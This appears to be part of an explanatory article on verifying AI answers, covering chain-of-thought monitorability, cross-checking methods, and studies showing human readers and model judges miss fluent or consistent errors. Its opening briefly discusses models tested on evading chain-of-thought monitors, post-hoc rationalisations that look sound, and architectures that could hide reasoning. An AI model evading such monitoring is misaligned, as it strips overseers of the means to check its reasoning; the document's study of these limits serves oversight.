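Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, got more encouraging results from several leading models on hard benchmarks. The models' reasoning scored high both on whether a person could follow it and on whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. But a well-made argument written after the fact could also score high, and the researchers say their method doesn't replace tests with models that try to evade detection.

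Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile because it depends on how developers currently build and train models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, a finding based largely on tests that told the model to evade monitoring.

New architectures could weaken the argument from necessity. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written tokens. The experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other developers extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps.

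### Checks that add evidence

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are more useful for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. To certify an answer, the manager needs a test that wrong answers often fail, and several such tests are available.

Recomputing the answer is the easiest check. If she puts 12 × $1,540 into a spreadsheet, she will get $18,480 and see that the model's answer of $18,840 is wrong, however well the model explained it. She also has to look at the lease to confirm that the rent is $1,540. With longer reasoning, she should recompute the steps that the conclusion depends on and look hardest at phrases such as "careful examination shows", where the model may have skipped the work.

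In mathematics, a formal proof is a stronger check. A person or a model writes the argument in a language such as Lean, and software checks that every step follows from the ones before. The software would have rejected the leap from one failed example to all values of n. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question, because software can verify a proof of the wrong theorem.

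Asking a question in both directions can expose an error even if the manager doesn't know the correct answer. The manager can ask whether Hartwell's rent is higher than Hartwood's and, in a new conversation, whether Hartwood's is higher than Hartwell's. If the model answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. If it answers no to both, the answers contradict each other only if the rents differ. One yes and one no is little evidence that the model is right, since a model that had swapped the two leases would also answer consistently.

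Finally, she can get an independent solution from someone or something that hasn't seen the first answer. How much their agreement is worth depends on how often a second solver would repeat a wrong answer. These invented figures again start from a 70% chance that the first answer is right:

| Second solution | Agrees with a right answer | Agrees with a wrong answer | Chance the first answer is right if they agree |
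|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, and the answer is a number | 90% | 1% | 99.5% |
| Independent, and the answer is yes or no | 90% | 10% | 95% |
| Shares most of the first model's errors | 90% | 60% | 78% |

Two solvers can easily give the same wrong answer to a yes-or-no question but are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by separate methods. Asking the same model again is often closest to the case in the last row, even if the new reasoning uses different words. For Hartwell's yearly rent, adding up the twelve payments in the bank records would be a better test, because it doesn't rely on the model, its notes or the multiplication.

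## How well readers and automatic judges catch fluent errors

People tend to find a chatbot more credible when its text is fluent or conversational, even if it is wrong. Automatic judges aren't a dependable substitute for human readers. In one test, even the best judge misjudged more than a quarter of scientific answers. In another, judges approved solutions with a wrong number in the middle as readily as sound ones. Anyone who relies on a human or automatic reviewer can measure these weaknesses by planting errors in text they have already checked.

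### Fluent and wrong against curt and right

Communication scientists at Radboud University found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave right answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

Readers may have rated the fluent but wrong system and the curt but right one equally because fluency made up for the errors, or because they cared about neither fluency nor accuracy. Telling which explanation is right requires ratings of a system that is fluent and right or one that is curt and wrong.

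An experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, described in McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, gives clearer evidence that style matters. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got back false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The replies were in either a more or a less conversational style, and people who got the more conversational version were more likely to find the information credible.

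Liao and Sundar also varied the help people had in checking the answer. Some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it, some could click if they wanted to, and the rest had no help. The icon alone didn't lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked, and some of them may have been more sceptical to begin with.

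The assistant's information was false, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false or more trusting of all answers, including correct ones. A reviewer test needs correct text as well as errors to distinguish these effects.

### Judging scientific answers

Researchers often use language models to grade other models, assuming the graders can spot errors reliably. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026), in *ReFACT*, tested this on 1,001 scientific explanations. They took highly rated answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum, and had Gemma 2 27B corrupt them. It reversed a statement in 527 answers and swapped a term for a wrong one in 474. For example, where an answer about immortality explained that cells sometimes copy "your DNA" incorrectly, the model wrote "your RNA". People then checked the corrupted answers and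 kept only those that were coherent, relevant and false.

In the first task, nine models judged whether a single answer contained an error. The table shows four of them. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the paper's precision and recall, assuming half of the answers were corrupted, which fits the paper's accuracy figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Corrupted answers caught | Original answers wrongly flagged |
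|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 75% | About 34% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 66% | About 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 90% | About 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 41% | About 18% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were equally accurate but would cause a user different problems. Llama caught nine in ten of the errors but also flagged more than half of the correct answers. If one answer in 20 were false, only about 8% of the answers it flagged would be false. GPT-4o mini raised the fewest false alarms of the four but missed most of the errors. A few of the false alarms may have been justified, since popular forum answers can contain mistakes.

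In the second task, the models saw the original and the corrupted answer side by side and had to say which one contained the error. Six of the nine models did worse than when they judged each answer separately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67% to 60%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 67% to 50%, which is chance. Gemma 3 12B was the clearest exception, improving from 65% to 71%. The second task should be no harder than the first, because a model that used its separate verdicts on the two answers, and guessed whenever they were the same, would be exactly as accurate as before.

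The models were also poor at locating errors. GPT-4o found 66% of the reversed statements but only 47% of the swapped terms, and Llama 3.3 70B found 69% and 13%. Wang and colleagues examined 5,826 wrong locations chosen by the Gemma and Llama models. In 61% of them, the marked text was unrelated to the real error, and was often a technical term, a name or a generic scientific phrase. A model can therefore correctly detect that an answer contains an error but misidentify the error.

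Even when the researchers marked the swapped term, GPT-4o restored the original only 28% of the time, but the scoring required the exact wording, so "DNA" instead of "your DNA" would count as a failure. Asking models to reason step by step didn't help them detect errors, and Gemma 3 27B did worse with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning than with a plain question. All nine models are old, and current ones may do better.

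An automatic judge can also give different verdicts on the same question. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports on a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether each of more than 700 scientific claims was true, repeating each question ten times in identical words. For several claims, it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

The "D" in the headline makes the result sound worse than it was. ChatGPT was right about 80% of the time, and the researchers then adjusted for guessing. A coin toss gets half of all true-or-false questions right, so

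(80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 60%

is the share of the possible improvement over guessing that ChatGPT achieved. The inconsistency is more useful to know about, because a user who asks once can't tell a steady verdict from a coin toss.

### Judges that follow the final answer

Judging a chain of thought should be easier in one respect, because a judge can recompute each step without looking anything up. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, September 2026) tests whether judges do this. It audits CoT-Pass@k, a score for reasoning models. The older score, Pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts reaches the right final answer, even by a lucky guess. CoT-Pass@k is meant to exclude lucky guesses by counting an attempt only if a judge model also approves its reasoning.

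The researchers took 720 correct solutions to maths problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, written by two small Qwen3.5 models. Software made four damaged copies of each, giving 3,600 versions including the originals. Every wrong number was close to the right one. Three models judged each version three times, with the majority deciding. The examples below apply the same edits to the egg problem, in which Janet earns $18.

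| Version | Example | Approved by DeepSeek V4-Flash | Approved by Qwen3.6 | Approved by R1-distill 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16 − 7 = 9, 9 × $2 = $18. Answer: $18 | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 16 − 7 = 8, 9 × $2 = $18. Answer: $18 | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 16 − 7 = 9. Answer: $18 | About 85% | About 92% | About 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 16 − 7 = 9, 9 × $2 = $18. Answer: $19 | 18% | 34% | 71% |
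| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 16 − 7 = 9, 9 × $2 = $19. Answer: $19 | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle of a solution made no detectable difference to any judge. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions where only the final answer was wrong, but a reader can catch that error without doing any maths, because the last line contradicts the one before it. When the wrong answer ran through the whole solution, that contradiction disappeared and both judges became more lenient. Qwen3.6 approved more than half of these solutions, although they contained more errors than those it mostly rejected.

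R1-distill 8B, the judge that CoT-Pass@k was designed to use, didn't follow this pattern. It approved most of the wrong answers whether or not the reasoning agreed with them, but slightly fewer when the reasoning agreed.

A lenient judge might treat one wrong number in the middle as a minor slip, especially if later steps don't use it. Taşaltı and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check by hand whether later steps did. Such leniency can't explain why consistent wrong answers did better than inconsistent ones. V4-Flash still rejected three quarters of the consistent wrong answers, possibly because it solved the problems itself. It could be useful for checking whether an answer is right, but much less so for checking whether the argument is sound.

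None of the judges was a leading developer's best model. Taşaltı and colleagues cite a study by Sun and colleagues that did test frontier models as judges, using solutions with valid answers but invalid reasoning. Those judges rated as many as half of the solutions flawless.

The audit also shows how a weak judge can go unnoticed. The CoT-Pass@k paper supported its choice of judge by showing that the judge agreed with larger models. But two judges that both base their verdicts on the final answer will agree whether or not either has checked the steps.

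With Qwen3.6 as the judge and 64 attempts per problem, requiring its approval lowered the scores of older Qwen2.5 models by 19.7 points on average, but those of newer models by only 4.1. The smaller drop could mean that the judge misses errors or that the newer models reason well, since even a perfect judge would reject little if the reasoning were good. The planted errors show that the judge's approval is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

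Some apparent rejections were unfinished judgements. When Gemma 4 judged the Qwen3.5 models' solutions to competition problems, it ran out of tokens in 33% to 54% of its judgements. The score counts these as missing approvals, so a solution can fail even if no judge rejected it.

### Testing a reviewer with planted errors

Suppose the property manager wants to know whether an assistant, or a second model, can catch errors in summaries of her leases. She collects 200 short passages that she has checked. She rewrites a random half as fluent prose and the rest as curt notes, keeping the facts the same and the length similar. Then she plants one error in a random half of each group. The reviewer sees every passage once, in mixed order, without knowing how many contain errors.

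These results are invented:

| Style | Errors caught | Clean passages wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 80% |
| Fluent | 30 of 50 (60%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 77% |

Accuracy hardly changes, but the reviewer misses twice as many errors in fluent text. The reviewer also wrongly flags fewer clean passages, so the reviewer is probably just more trusting of fluent text. If fluency made errors harder to see, the rate of false alarms would stay about the same.

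A standard measure from the psychology of perception, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), separates the two:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of clean passages flagged)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. The reviewer's d′ is 1.7 for curt text and 1.8 for fluent text, so it tells good passages from bad ones about equally well in both. Asking it to flag anything doubtful might therefore be enough. If d′ had been lower for fluent text, the reviewer would need more information, such as the relevant lease clause beside each claim.

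With 50 passages in each group, the true difference in errors caught could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points to nearly 40.

The manager should plant several kinds of error, because the audit's judges reacted so differently to them. The correct yearly rent for Hartwell is 12 × $1,540 = $18,480. One passage might have a wrong number in the working but the right total, and another the right working but a wrong total. A third might give the monthly rent as $1,450 and the total as $17,400. The arithmetic in the third is correct, so a reviewer needs the lease to catch the error. The reviewer should have the same documents in the test as in real use. For a mathematician grading a model's proofs, a good planted error is an invalid step towards a true conclusion, because a grader who recognises the result but doesn't check the steps will miss it.

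The reviewer should also have to point to each error, and given the ReFACT results, the manager should count an error as caught only if the reviewer identifies that error. If the reviewer flags a passage for some other reason, the manager should consider the reason before dismissing it, since she may have missed a real mistake when she first checked the text.

When the judge is a model, the tester should also give it each passage several times, in separate conversations, and record how often the verdict changes. She should count answers that end without a verdict separately. She should also settle the instructions before the test, because Jia and Mu's results depended heavily on what they told their judge to count as a correction.

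When people are the judges, it is worth recording what they do as well as their verdict. In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between doubting a response, checking it and relying on it, and find that researchers often confuse the three. An assistant might suspect that $1,450 is wrong, not have time to open the lease, and copy the figure into a letter anyway. If the manager asked only how credible the passage seemed, the assistant would look like a careful reviewer. She should therefore also note whether he opened the lease and which rent he put in the letter.
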